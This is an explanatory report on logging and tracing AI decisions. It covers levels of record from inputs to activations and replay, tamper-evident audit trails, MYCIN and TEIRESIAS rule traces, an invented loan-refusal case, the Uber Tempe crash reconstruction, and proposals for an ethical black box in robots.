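# Recording the internal states of AI systems, and making the recording compulsory

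## What can be recorded when an AI system makes a decision

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in decisions about loans, medical care, hiring and public services. When such a decision is wrong, the operator (the person or organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its use) has to find the faulty step using only the records the system produced. The record is usually a log, a time-ordered file of events that the system writes as it runs. A log detailed enough for a reader to follow the steps from an input to a decision is called a trace.

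A system also has an internal state, which consists of the values it holds between input and output that its users never see. These include the rules it applied, intermediate scores, and the numbers inside a neural network. Computers normally overwrite these values within moments, so people can inspect them after a bad decision only if the system saved them or can produce them again.

### One decision from input to action

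Suppose a bank receives a mortgage application consisting of a form, three payslips and a letter from an employer. Software assesses the application, and the bank refuses the loan.

The bank can keep the documents and the time they arrived. It also needs the figures a clerk typed from them, because many automated decision systems still involve manual data entry (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, 2021).

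Next the software prepares the input. It reads text off the scanned payslips, converts monthly pay to yearly pay and may fill an empty field with a default value. Any of these steps can go wrong, and a log of the values before and after each one lets an engineer find the error. If a language model assesses the application, the software also assembles the text the model will receive: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the applicant's documents and whatever the software has looked up. TRACE, the auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), saves this whole text before every call to the model, so a researcher can read what the model received instead of guessing it from the answer.

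The assessment then produces a score, a label or a piece of text. A log can record that output and any threshold the software applied to it. Finally, the output leads to an action, such as a letter, a change to a database entry or a task for a loan officer. Cobbe and colleagues consider these later steps worth recording, along with any human review, because a loan officer who accepted the score without questioning it is also part of the decision.

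### Rules, networks and tokens

What can be recorded during the assessment itself depends on the kind of system. A rule-based program uses knowledge that people have written as rules of the form "if this condition holds, draw this conclusion". The bank might have a rule that refers applicants to an underwriter if they have held their job for less than a year, unless they moved within the same profession. The program compares its rules with the facts of the case, and each rule that is triggered adds a conclusion that may trigger further rules. A log of the triggered rules in order, with the facts that triggered each, is close to a full account of the decision. If the program had applied the one-year rule to somebody covered by the exception, an auditor could see this in the log.

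Nobody writes such rules for a neural network. Developers train it on large numbers of examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units, or neurons. The neurons sit in layers, and data pass from one layer to the next. In a network for images, the early layers may pick out edges and the deeper ones faces. The number that a neuron computes for a particular input is its activation. The weights stay the same from one applicant to the next but the activations differ, so the activations are the part of the network's state that is specific to a single decision.

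A language model works on text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) describes how the model turns each token into a list of numbers, and how each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to that list. One part of the adjustment, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The model uses the final lists to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The process then repeats with the new token added to the text.

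*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers that keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. Saving this list after every layer produces 131,072 numbers per token. None of them is labelled with a term such as "income" or "employment". If the network has learned from old files to class a certain kind of contract as unemployment, it contains no line where an auditor could read the error.

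### Agents and transcripts

The bank's system may also be an agent, which is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps towards a goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats this ability to act and directly affect other systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the goal and an account of what has happened so far, writes some reasoning and requests a tool, such as a search of the land registry. Ordinary software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, runs the search, adds the result to the account and calls the model again. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that such loops range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) estimates that an agent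 working through a loan application with several documents might make hundreds of calls to other programs. The model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. A transcript is the record of one whole run, including the instructions, the chain of thought, the tool calls and the tool outputs.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes two places in this loop where recording can happen. Developers can build the recording into the agent's software, which gives it access to plans and reasoning, or they can intercept traffic at the agent's boundary, for instance at a gateway that handles its requests to tools. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) mostly takes the built-in approach. Its software wraps the agent's functions and writes one entry when a function starts and another when it finishes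 or fails. Every entry has an identifier, a time and a label showing whether it records what the agent executed, what the model wrote as reasoning, or what passed between the agent and outside systems.

### Four levels of record

The least that an operator can usefully keep is a record of inputs and actions: the application as it arrived, the refusal as it went out, the time of each. With it the bank can settle whether the third payslip ever reached the system and whether the letter went to the right person. It cannot learn from it why these documents led to a refusal. (The "ethical black box" for robots that bidt, a Bavarian research institute, has presented on its blog starts from here and adds the robot's internal state.)

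A transcript adds the steps in between. An investigator can use it to find where the agent misread a payslip, overlooked an error message or searched the wrong register, but cannot tell from it whether the written reasoning actually produced the decision, a property that researchers call faithfulness. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches kinds of record with kinds of cause. In its scheme, a user's prompts help explain only the circumstances of a run, while reasoning traces also help identify flaws in the system's design and the agent's errors of observation, understanding, decision and execution. The paper cautions that a model's stated reasoning is not always faithful.

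Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it produces text. With suitable methods, a researcher could use them to test whether the network had classed the applicant as unemployed, even if its written reasoning never mentioned employment. But nobody can tell from the saved numbers alone what a pattern means or whether it changed the outcome.

The remaining level is the data needed for replay, which means running a recorded computation again to obtain the same output and inspect its internal states. This data includes the exact input, model version, and settings. Two of the settings matter because the software usually picks each token partly by chance. The temperature controls how much chance is involved, and the random seed is the number from which the computer generates its seemingly random choices. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include both settings where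 they are not sensitive. The name under which a company offers a model may not always refer to the same model, so TRACE records both the name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports.

If a replay succeeds, an engineer can inspect internal values that nobody saved, or change one payslip and see whether the system still refuses. Replay does not work if the provider has withdrawn the model, or if the land registry has since changed and nobody kept its original reply.

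Replay data can take up far less space than activations and still give access to them, and a transcript can exist without either, so these levels do not form a strict hierarchy. Wang and colleagues conclude that detailed logs are not necessarily sufficient evidence. Ezell and colleagues give the example of snapshots of an agent's browser, which may not show whether the user agreed to a data policy in an earlier session.

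### What a record is for

An engineer looking for a fault wants detailed records of one run and of a few similar runs that went well. Names and approvals hardly matter for this.

Records of how an AI system was configured and released matter a great deal to anyone trying to hold a person or an organisation responsible for its decisions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards a product that the underwriters later find unsuitable. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was live, which settings were active and who approved the release. In many current deployments, Ojewale and colleagues write, these facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. *Accountability Capture* (2025) distinguishes between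 records from a system, which describe how it actually functioned, and records about it. Which kind accountability requires depends on who is asking, because a regulator and a professional peer need different things.

A record that may end up before a regulator or a court should also be hard to falsify without detection. The usual method is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. In the design by Ojewale and colleagues, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so if someone later alters an old entry, the stored hashes no longer match. This makes the log tamper-evident, which means an auditor can detect changes but the log doesn't prevent them. Someone who controls the whole file could recompute the entire chain, so stronger versions add signatures or store hashes with an outside service. The chain helps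 only partly with completeness, the property that the log contains every event it should. An auditor can use it to detect a deleted entry, but not an event that the system never recorded. The chain also establishes only the order of events, which its designers acknowledge does not establish cause.

A record can also be useful to the system that produced it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* mentions ReasoningBank, a method that distils reusable reasoning strategies from an agent's experience, with the agent judging its own attempts. Other researchers work directly on the internal state. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) claims that models can monitor and control their own activations, and MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* describes early efforts to train models to report their internal computations faithfully. However, giving the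 system access to the record can conflict with some kinds of audit. TRACE, for example, deliberately hides its logging software from the agent.

### Three meanings of "non-optional"

People who call for "non-optional" recording may be asking for quite different things.

Compulsory recording may mean that the system itself cannot skip the recording. Some current designs fall well short of this. The agent in *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) logs its decisions and reasons on every run, but users can edit the instruction file that specifies what it records. In AgentTrace, a failure of the logging software never holds up the agent, which is sensible for a monitoring tool but allows the agent to carry on unrecorded.

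Or they may mean that the operator cannot switch the recording off. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, sets a weaker requirement. Operators can still switch the logging off, but they must log each time anyone activates, pauses or stops it.

In law, compulsory recording means that nobody may run the system without a record. The European Union's AI Act partly achieves this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to design them for automatic logging, a duty that *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) examines. A legal duty does not by itself make it impossible to turn the recorder off. Even when an agent cannot bypass its recorder, the operator may delete the files every night.

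### Where people disagree

The widest disagreement is over what to keep. Some would settle for sealed inputs and actions, while others want the transcript, the activations or enough information to replay the decision. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) points out that no list of relevant events can be complete, so designers cannot settle the disagreement by writing one in advance. Trust is also an issue, as much in the people who hold the log as in the reasoning written in it. Whether to make recording compulsory is a separate dispute, since operators have to pay for storage and accept slower systems, and may have their own reasons to keep fewer records.

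Someone also has to decide who may read the record. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) requires organisations to define which people and systems can read, query or export the logs, and to state whether they would receive an alert if anyone tampered with the logging. In the mortgage case, the applicant's payslips are in the same file as the evidence of the bank's mistake. The applicant, the bank, the model's supplier and the regulator each have their own reasons for wanting that file disclosed or kept confidential.

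## How a trace exposes a misapplied rule or a wrong classification

People who disagree about what an operator should keep still agree that a trace helps engineers find the step that caused a wrong answer. People usually complain only that the answer was wrong, which doesn't tell an engineer what to fix. Once the engineer knows which step was wrong, it can be repaired. Researchers did this in the 1970s, on programs small enough for a person to read every step.

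### WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford, advised doctors on infections. It asked the doctor questions, worked out which organisms were probably responsible and recommended drugs. Its medical knowledge consisted of rules. Rule 009, for example, identifies an organism as *Neisseria* if its Gram stain (a laboratory dye test) is negative and it is round. The rule's certainty factor of 0.8 expresses how strongly its author believed the conclusion when the conditions hold. MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that conclude an identity and checked their conditions. Each unknown condition became a new goal, which the program tried to settle by applying more rules or asking the doctor.

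MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), describes how Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on, and how the group then made the display readable in English. The chapter also credits a 1973 essay by Gorry at MIT. Gorry argued that for experts to improve a program directly, the program had to identify the steps of a deduction and the facts behind them, so that the experts could correct them. Randall Davis, who joined the project soon afterwards, built the record that made this practical.

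That record is the history tree, which *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes in detail. Each node is a goal. It lists the question the program asked the doctor, if any, and every rule the program tried, noting whether the rule succeeded and, if it failed, why. In the fragment shown in the paper, Rule 009 failed at its first condition and Rule 003 succeeded.

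A doctor who typed WHY moved up this tree. In one consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY displayed Rule 037, which had three conditions established and one outstanding. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule would conclude, with a certainty factor of 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displayed Rule 003, which used the family to identify the organism. HOW moved down the tree. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could live with or without oxygen, it displayed Rule 027 and its certainty factors. When the doctor asked about the Gram stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

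That reply helps anyone looking for a fault, because it separates what the doctor typed from what the program inferred. If the Gram stain is wrong, somebody misread a slide or hit the wrong key, and no rule needs changing. The explanations also came directly from the record of the rules that had run, so they matched the computation, whereas the reasoning a language model writes out may not.

### Following the record back to a missing rule

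Davis then wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that led a medical expert back through MYCIN's record to the source of a mistake. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints a whole session. MYCIN has named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as probable causes of a blood infection. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* are missing.

TEIRESIAS starts with the organism that should not have appeared. It displays Rule 184, which produced the conclusion, and the facts that satisfied the rule's four conditions. The expert considers the rule correct but thinks it should have failed for this patient, because its first condition requires the organism's category to be unknown and the category should have been Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays Rules 116 and 050, the two rules that could have established that category, and stars the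 conditions that failed. The expert finds nothing wrong with either rule and agrees that neither should have succeeded here, so the only remaining possibility is that MYCIN lacks a rule.

So the expert, with help from TEIRESIAS on the wording, writes Rule 383: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site and the organism entered through the gut, there is evidence of 0.8 for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then reruns the case on the answers saved from the original consultation. *Pseudomonas* no longer appears in the results. The two missing organisms now do, because another rule that had failed for lack of a category now succeeds.

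Rule 184 appeared to be at fault, but it was sound. An engineer who could see only the rules that had fired might well have rewritten it, making its conclusions wrong for other patients. The expert could look beyond Rule 184 because the history tree also kept the rules that had failed, each with the condition that stopped it. Many logs today lack this information because programmers tend to record what a program did and leave out what it tried.

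The session is a demonstration under favourable conditions. Davis created the fault himself by deleting a rule, which he chose so that the session would show as many of the program's features as possible. He also assumed that the software applying the rules was free of bugs. The expert had to supply the right answer at every step. For example, the trace showed that MYCIN had left the category unknown, but a doctor had to identify it.

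### What a list of fired rules leaves out

TEIRESIAS required anyone who added a rule to type in a reason for it. Davis explains that the project's experts had occasionally been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make very little sense.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found that MYCIN's rules lacked the reasons behind them when he tried to use them to teach medical students. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contains nothing about bones or teeth. A trace can show that the rule fired for a seven-year-old. If the child is dangerously ill and the other drugs have failed, whether to make an exception depends on the harm the rule prevents, which the trace doesn't record. This limits the use of traces for finding misapplied rules, because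 a rule's reason is often the best guide to its exceptions.

Clancey found more unstated reasoning in the way people had written the rules. One rule requires a patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic, and the age condition acts as a screen, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics. MYCIN also tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so the history tree may show the program evaluating one disease before another even though nobody chose that order. In rules about causes, the certainty factors generally combine the probability of a diagnosis with a judgement of how important it is to consider it when choosing treatment, so an auditor would be wrong to read 0.4 as a 40 per cent chance.

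William Swartout made a similar complaint about a program from MIT that advised on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is even slightly too high. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* includes a trace for a patient with myxedema, a thyroid disorder. It shows that the program set the "factor of reduction" to 0.67, added the disorder to one list and removed it from another. The trace is accurate, but much of it is bookkeeping, and a doctor cannot learn from it why the disorder calls for less of the drug. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such a program to a recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for.

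Swartout's remedy was to record how the program was designed as well as what it did when it ran. He rebuilt major portions of the digitalis advisor by having a second program write them from textbook facts and general principles, such as giving less of a drug if something in the patient makes its dangerous effects worse. The second program recorded how it derived each step, and the advisor could use that record to justify what it did. His evidence that doctors wanted justifications was thin, since it came from an informal trial in 1979 in which medical students and fellows asked questions aloud and he answered them himself, with no formal analysis afterwards.

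The expert using TEIRESIAS still found the missing rule without a stored account of why the other rules held, because he already knew the medicine. The objection matters when the rule itself may be wrong, or when the person reading the trace is not an expert. An operator can partly answer it with little effort by recording each rule's author, date, purpose and known exceptions once, and having every trace refer to that entry. This is harder for a learned classifier, which has no author to ask for the reason.

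### Programs that check their own reasoning

TEIRESIAS still needed a person to judge each step. In the 1990s several researchers tried to automate this by giving a program a trace of its own reasoning and something to compare the trace with.

*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes Meta-AQUA, a program that reads short stories and tries to explain what happens in them. In one story, Lynn hits a ball hard during a game with Elvis. If the program's only explanation for hitting is that people hit things to hurt them, it predicts that Lynn wants to hurt the ball. The story then says that she wanted the ball to reach Elvis in left field. The trace stores the prediction, the program's grounds for it and the explanation that turned out to be right. When the two explanations disagree, Meta-AQUA works back through the trace to find the cause, in this case that it had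 no other explanation for hitting. It then sets learning goals, such as acquiring the new explanation and telling it apart from the old one, and puts its learning methods in an order that will achieve them.

Cox and Ram found that this version did significantly better than one that had no learning goals and went straight from failure to learning method. When the learning methods ran in an arbitrary order, the program could end up worse than if it had learned nothing. A system that repairs itself from its logs may therefore do harm if it diagnoses a fault correctly but repairs it carelessly. However, the comparison does not measure the value of the trace by itself, and the stories came from a generator built into the program. *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, which Cox later wrote with Oates and Perlis, uses Meta-AQUA as one of two examples of approaches that suffer from "numerous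 problems and lack of detail".

ROBBIE, described in *Introspective Learning for Case-Based Planning* (Fox, 1995), uses a different standard of comparison, a model of how its own planning ought to go. The program plans routes through simulated streets by looking up an old route that resembles the new problem and adapting it. The model consists of assertions about each stage of this process. One assertion is that no route in memory resembles the current problem more closely than the route the program retrieved. As the planner works, it sends messages to a monitor, which checks them against the assertions. If one fails, the monitor searches related assertions for the cause. Often the fault is in the index, the set of features the program uses to look up old routes, and the repair is to add a feature that it had been ignoring.

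Fox gives the example of a driver who knows that one-way streets exist but forgets to check for them when planning a route. She has the right knowledge but fails to apply it properly, and a misapplied rule differs from a bad rule in the same way.

Researchers disagreed about how detailed the model should be. Fox and Leake (1994), in *Introspective Reasoning in a Case-Based Planner*, argue that an earlier model, made of general assertions that would suit many planners, could cover a wide range of failures but could not easily specify their causes. They arranged their own model in levels, from general to specific.

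In Fox's experiments, ROBBIE generally reached more of its destinations when it could correct its index than when it could only store new routes. Shuffling the problems into random order lowered the success rate of both versions, but the self-correcting one declined more slowly. The two versions performed almost equally on the least favourable sequence. The experiments used small simulated maps, and ROBBIE could find only departures from a model that Fox had written. Nobody has such a model for the inside of a large neural network. Writing one for the ordinary software around a network is quite feasible, and an operator could check every logged decision against an assertion such as "no rule applies when its exception is satisfied".

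### One refusal, two different faults

In this invented example, a bank's classifier reads the documents in a loan application and assigns the applicant an employment type. It labels the applicant self-employed if its score for that type is at least 0.50. Rule 12 then requires self-employed applicants to supply three years of accounts, unless they hold a signed contract with at least 12 months left.

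Anna and Boris each score 0.62 and each supply one year of accounts. The bank refuses both. Anna is in fact an employee of an umbrella company, which pays her a monthly wage for working on projects for various clients. Boris is self-employed and has a contract with 14 months to run.

If the bank logs only outputs, which hold less information than a trace would, it has two identical entries, both reading "refused, fewer than three years of accounts". Nobody can find either mistake from them, and a reviewer might reasonably take both refusals to be correct.

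| Logged field | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| Documents received | payslips, employer's letter | invoices, contract |
| Label and score | self-employed, 0.62 | self-employed, 0.62 |
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Months left on contract | no contract found | 14 |
| Exception to Rule 12 | tested, not satisfied | not tested |
| Rule 12 | applied | applied |
| Output | refused | refused |

In Anna's case, the rule worked as its author intended, but the label it received contradicts her payslips, so the fault is in the classifier. Boris's label is right. The software read his contract correctly but never tested the exception, so the fault is in the code that applies the rule. If the entry for the exception had been "tested, satisfied" and the rule had applied anyway, the engineer would look at how the code uses the test result. If the months field had been blank although the contract was in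 the file, the engineer would suspect the program that reads documents.

Both applicants have the same score, so a reviewer cannot tell from the score alone whether either label is correct. To know that Anna's label is wrong, somebody has to compare it with her documents, just as the expert in Davis's session had to know the right category. The bank should still log the threshold, because it may later change it. At a threshold of 0.70, for example, neither applicant would have the label, and a reviewer who saw only the scores could not tell why the rule had applied.

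A single trace also can't show whether Anna's case was isolated or one of many. Suppose the bank collects the 400 refusals it made under Rule 12 in a year and groups them by the classifier's score. A clerk then draws 30 files at random from each group and checks each file's label against its documents.

| Score | Refusals | Files checked | Wrong labels | Estimated wrong labels in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
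| 0.50 to 0.59 | 90 | 30 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 110 | 30 | 18 | 66 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 80 | 30 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 120 | 30 | 1 | 4 |

The last column is the share of wrong labels in the sample multiplied by the size of the group, so 18 out of 30 becomes 66 out of 110. In total, about 114 of the 400 refusals, or 28 per cent, are based on a wrong label.

The bank learns more from the pattern of errors than from the total. The errors peak in the sixties. If the classifier were merely unsure about borderline applicants, errors should be most common just above the threshold and become rarer from there. The clerk rechecks the 18 wrong labels in that group and finds that 15 belong to people paid by umbrella companies. The classifier has evidently learned to treat their payslips as a sign of self-employment.

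Retraining the classifier on correctly labelled payslips from umbrella companies addresses the cause of the wrong labels. Raising the threshold to 0.70 instead would remove about 102 wrong labels, but it would also remove the label from about 98 people who really are self-employed, and Rule 12 would stop applying to them.

Boris's problem shows up when the refusals are grouped by the exception field. Of the 400 refusals, 25 have "not tested" in that field. They are spread across all the scores, and all date from after a software release on 3 March. That points to a programming error in the release, and the bank can find all 25 applicants with one search.

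A wrong classification can also lead to a wrong approval. If the classifier labels a self-employed applicant as an employee, Rule 12 never applies and the applicant may get a loan that the bank's policy forbids. Nobody complains about such a decision, so the bank will find it only if it also keeps traces of approvals and has a clerk check a sample of them.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), was driving itself with a human operator at the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from data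 the car recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | radar detects her; no predicted path into the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | lidar detects her; predicted to stay still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | predicted to stay still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches repeatedly between vehicle and other | prediction switches between staying still and travelling along the next lane |
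| 2.6 | bicycle | predicted to stay still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | warning sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | | operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour for most of this time and hit her at 39. A record of speed, steering and braking alone would have shown only that the car barely slowed, as it might also have done if the sensors had missed her in the dark. Investigators might then have asked for better sensors. The fuller record showed that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, so they focused on the software.

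The software's response to the changing labels was a worse fault than the changes themselves. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her movement. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept treating her as a new object and assuming she would stay where she was. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to make a prediction, it expected her to follow the lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

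The record contains both kinds of fault from the loan example. "Vehicle" was a wrong classification. The software also misapplied the rule that an object with a new label has no past, which was sensible for something that had just come into view, to an object it had been tracking for seconds. Repairing that rule might have mattered more than improving the labels, because an object moving steadily into the car's path is a reason to slow down whatever it is.

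The last second exposed two further design decisions. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It then braked hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually. The recorded data show the delay, but the reason came from the company, which had worried that false alarms would make the car brake unnecessarily. Clancey and Swartout had found the same gap in their medical programs. The timeline also doesn't explain what in the lidar data made the label change, which for a neural network requires examining the activations.

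Uber later ran revised software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the company, the new version identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it.

The safety board named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been distracted by her phone. The board listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Some of the evidence about the operator came from a camera that pointed into the car.

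## The view that a sealed recorder of inputs and actions is enough

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because the car had recorded its sensor data and its software's decisions. The family of someone hurt near a care robot may have no comparable record. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor data and "relevant internal status data" so that investigators could discover how and why a robot caused an accident.

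Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, wants the law to require a recorder in all robots and some AIs (*Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, 2019). The recorder would keep a time-stamped log of the system's internal state, its key decisions and samples of its sensor data.

Supporters have differed over how much internal state to record. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) calls for recording the successive states of a robot's "ethical governor", the software that checks its actions against ethical rules, so that an investigator can find out exactly why it decided wrongly. An article by the project's researchers in The Next Web (2022) describes a recorder of just the robot's inputs and corresponding actions, which is much easier to build.

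### Learning from aviation

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) bases the case for a recorder on how other industries learn from accidents. Investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Witnesses can give only part of the answer, because they may arrive late or misremember, and they cannot see inside the machine. Without recorded data to check witnesses' accounts, a family depends on the goodwill of the manufacturer, which may not know what happened either.

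The paper predicts that accidents will become more common as robots leave the factory. Industrial robots mostly work inside safety cages and have trained operators. Social robots, which interact directly with people, work in homes, schools and hospitals among children and frail adults. The prediction seems reasonable, but there are few figures to test it against. The researchers knew only from press reports that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping centre.

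Flight recorders came into use on larger aircraft in 1958 and are now standard equipment, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Early models stored little more than the time, navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 values, including autopilot settings and the condition of components. A separate device records sound in the cockpit.

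Much of this design would suit a robot. Fields fixed in advance make a recorder easier for an investigator to read. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and then overwrites the oldest, so nobody has to empty it. A rugged case protects the data in a crash.

No independent agency exists to read the recordings from robots. The first national agency for investigating air accidents dates from 1915, 43 years before the flight recorder, so aviation already had people who knew how to conduct an inquiry. In 2020 Winfield and colleagues could name no such agency for social robots. They doubted that England's care regulator or Britain's workplace safety regulator had the necessary expertise.

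Aviation also separates safety investigations from blame. The 2020 paper explains that the information investigators collect after a major air accident may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Winfield and Jirotka, however, also want their recorder to help establish accountability and responsibility. A manufacturer that expects its recorder's data to appear in court has a reason to record as little as possible, so robot makers may cooperate less readily than airlines do.

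The recorder's supporters expect investigators to need other evidence as well to explain an accident. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues consider the recorder a safety mechanism only when it is part of an investigation that also draws on witnesses and experts. The question is therefore whether a log of inputs and actions gives a competent investigator enough to work with.

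### The 2022 draft standard

The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues published in 2022 specifies what the recorder's software should store. One "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it. One "data data" record gives the number of entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. All other entries are "robot data" records, and the software overwrites the oldest of these once the storage is full.

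A robot data record can include the battery level, the WiFi connection, sensor readings, a sound clip, a camera picture and the text of a user's command. For each motor, it can include the position the software commanded and the position the motor reached, which lets an investigator distinguish a bad command from a jammed motor. The record also has a field for a numerical decision code and a reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and logs code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". Two of its eight infrared sensors have higher readings than the rest, so a reader can check the reason against the sensor data.

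The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensors every two seconds, pictures every ten seconds or less often, and commands when they occur. This takes little storage. Pictures of 307,200 bytes, the size in the draft's example, come to about 2.7 gigabytes a day if taken every ten seconds. But two seconds is a long time in some accidents. In the Tempe crash, a log with this timing would have had two or three entries for the sequence of changing labels.

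The draft also requires very little. A robot data record must contain the time, its own size and a checksum. The checksum is a number computed from the record to reveal accidental damage. Everything else is optional, including the robot's decision and the reason for it. Because the checksum uses a non-cryptographic hash, somebody who alters a record can easily compute a new checksum to match, so the log is not tamper-evident. The draft has no dedicated field for the version of the robot's control software, although a manufacturer could add one. It does not cover hardware, so it does not specify a protective case.

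However, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that logging cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft acknowledges that this conflicts with another of its aims, letting users ask a robot why it did something. To answer from the log, the robot would have to read its own recorder.

### Prototypes and staged accidents

Winfield began with a prototype for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled research robot. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) gives the prototype's data structure, which covers two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery and a decision code, but not the robot's camera or accelerometer. Winfield wanted most of the software to work on any robot, but someone still has to write the data collection function for each model and define its decision codes. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) mentions that the team also tested a recorder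 on a robot called MIRO, but gives no results.

These prototypes show that the recorder is feasible, but not that it helps anyone explain an accident. RoboTIPS, a British research project led by Jirotka, tested whether it helps by staging accidents with volunteers. The investigators did not know the script, but they could question the witnesses, inspect the robot and read its log.

*Our first mock social robot accident and investigation* (Winfield, 2022) describes a pilot exercise in April 2022 with Pepper, a humanoid robot. A volunteer played an elderly resident lying injured on the kitchen floor while the robot wandered aimlessly. The two investigators correctly worked out the robot's role. The RoboTIPS news page (2025) reports that investigators succeeded again in the full exercise that July. In June 2023 the project used a scenario in which a girl had become dangerously attached to a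 toy robot dog, and a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the project staged only the investigation, and the investigators found the cause.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account of the third exercise. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker, Paul, wore a powered frame that helped him lift boxes. Its recorder was designed to store 12 values a second, including muscle signals and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow joint. In the story, Paul gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on working alone until a box falls on his face.

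The investigators explained the second accident with high confidence. Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, which they took as evidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, since the organisers had disconnected it as planned. The paper calls this evidence "clear and unambiguous", but later acknowledges that a log full of zeros could also mean a fault in the recorder. It recommends adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is powered up and working.

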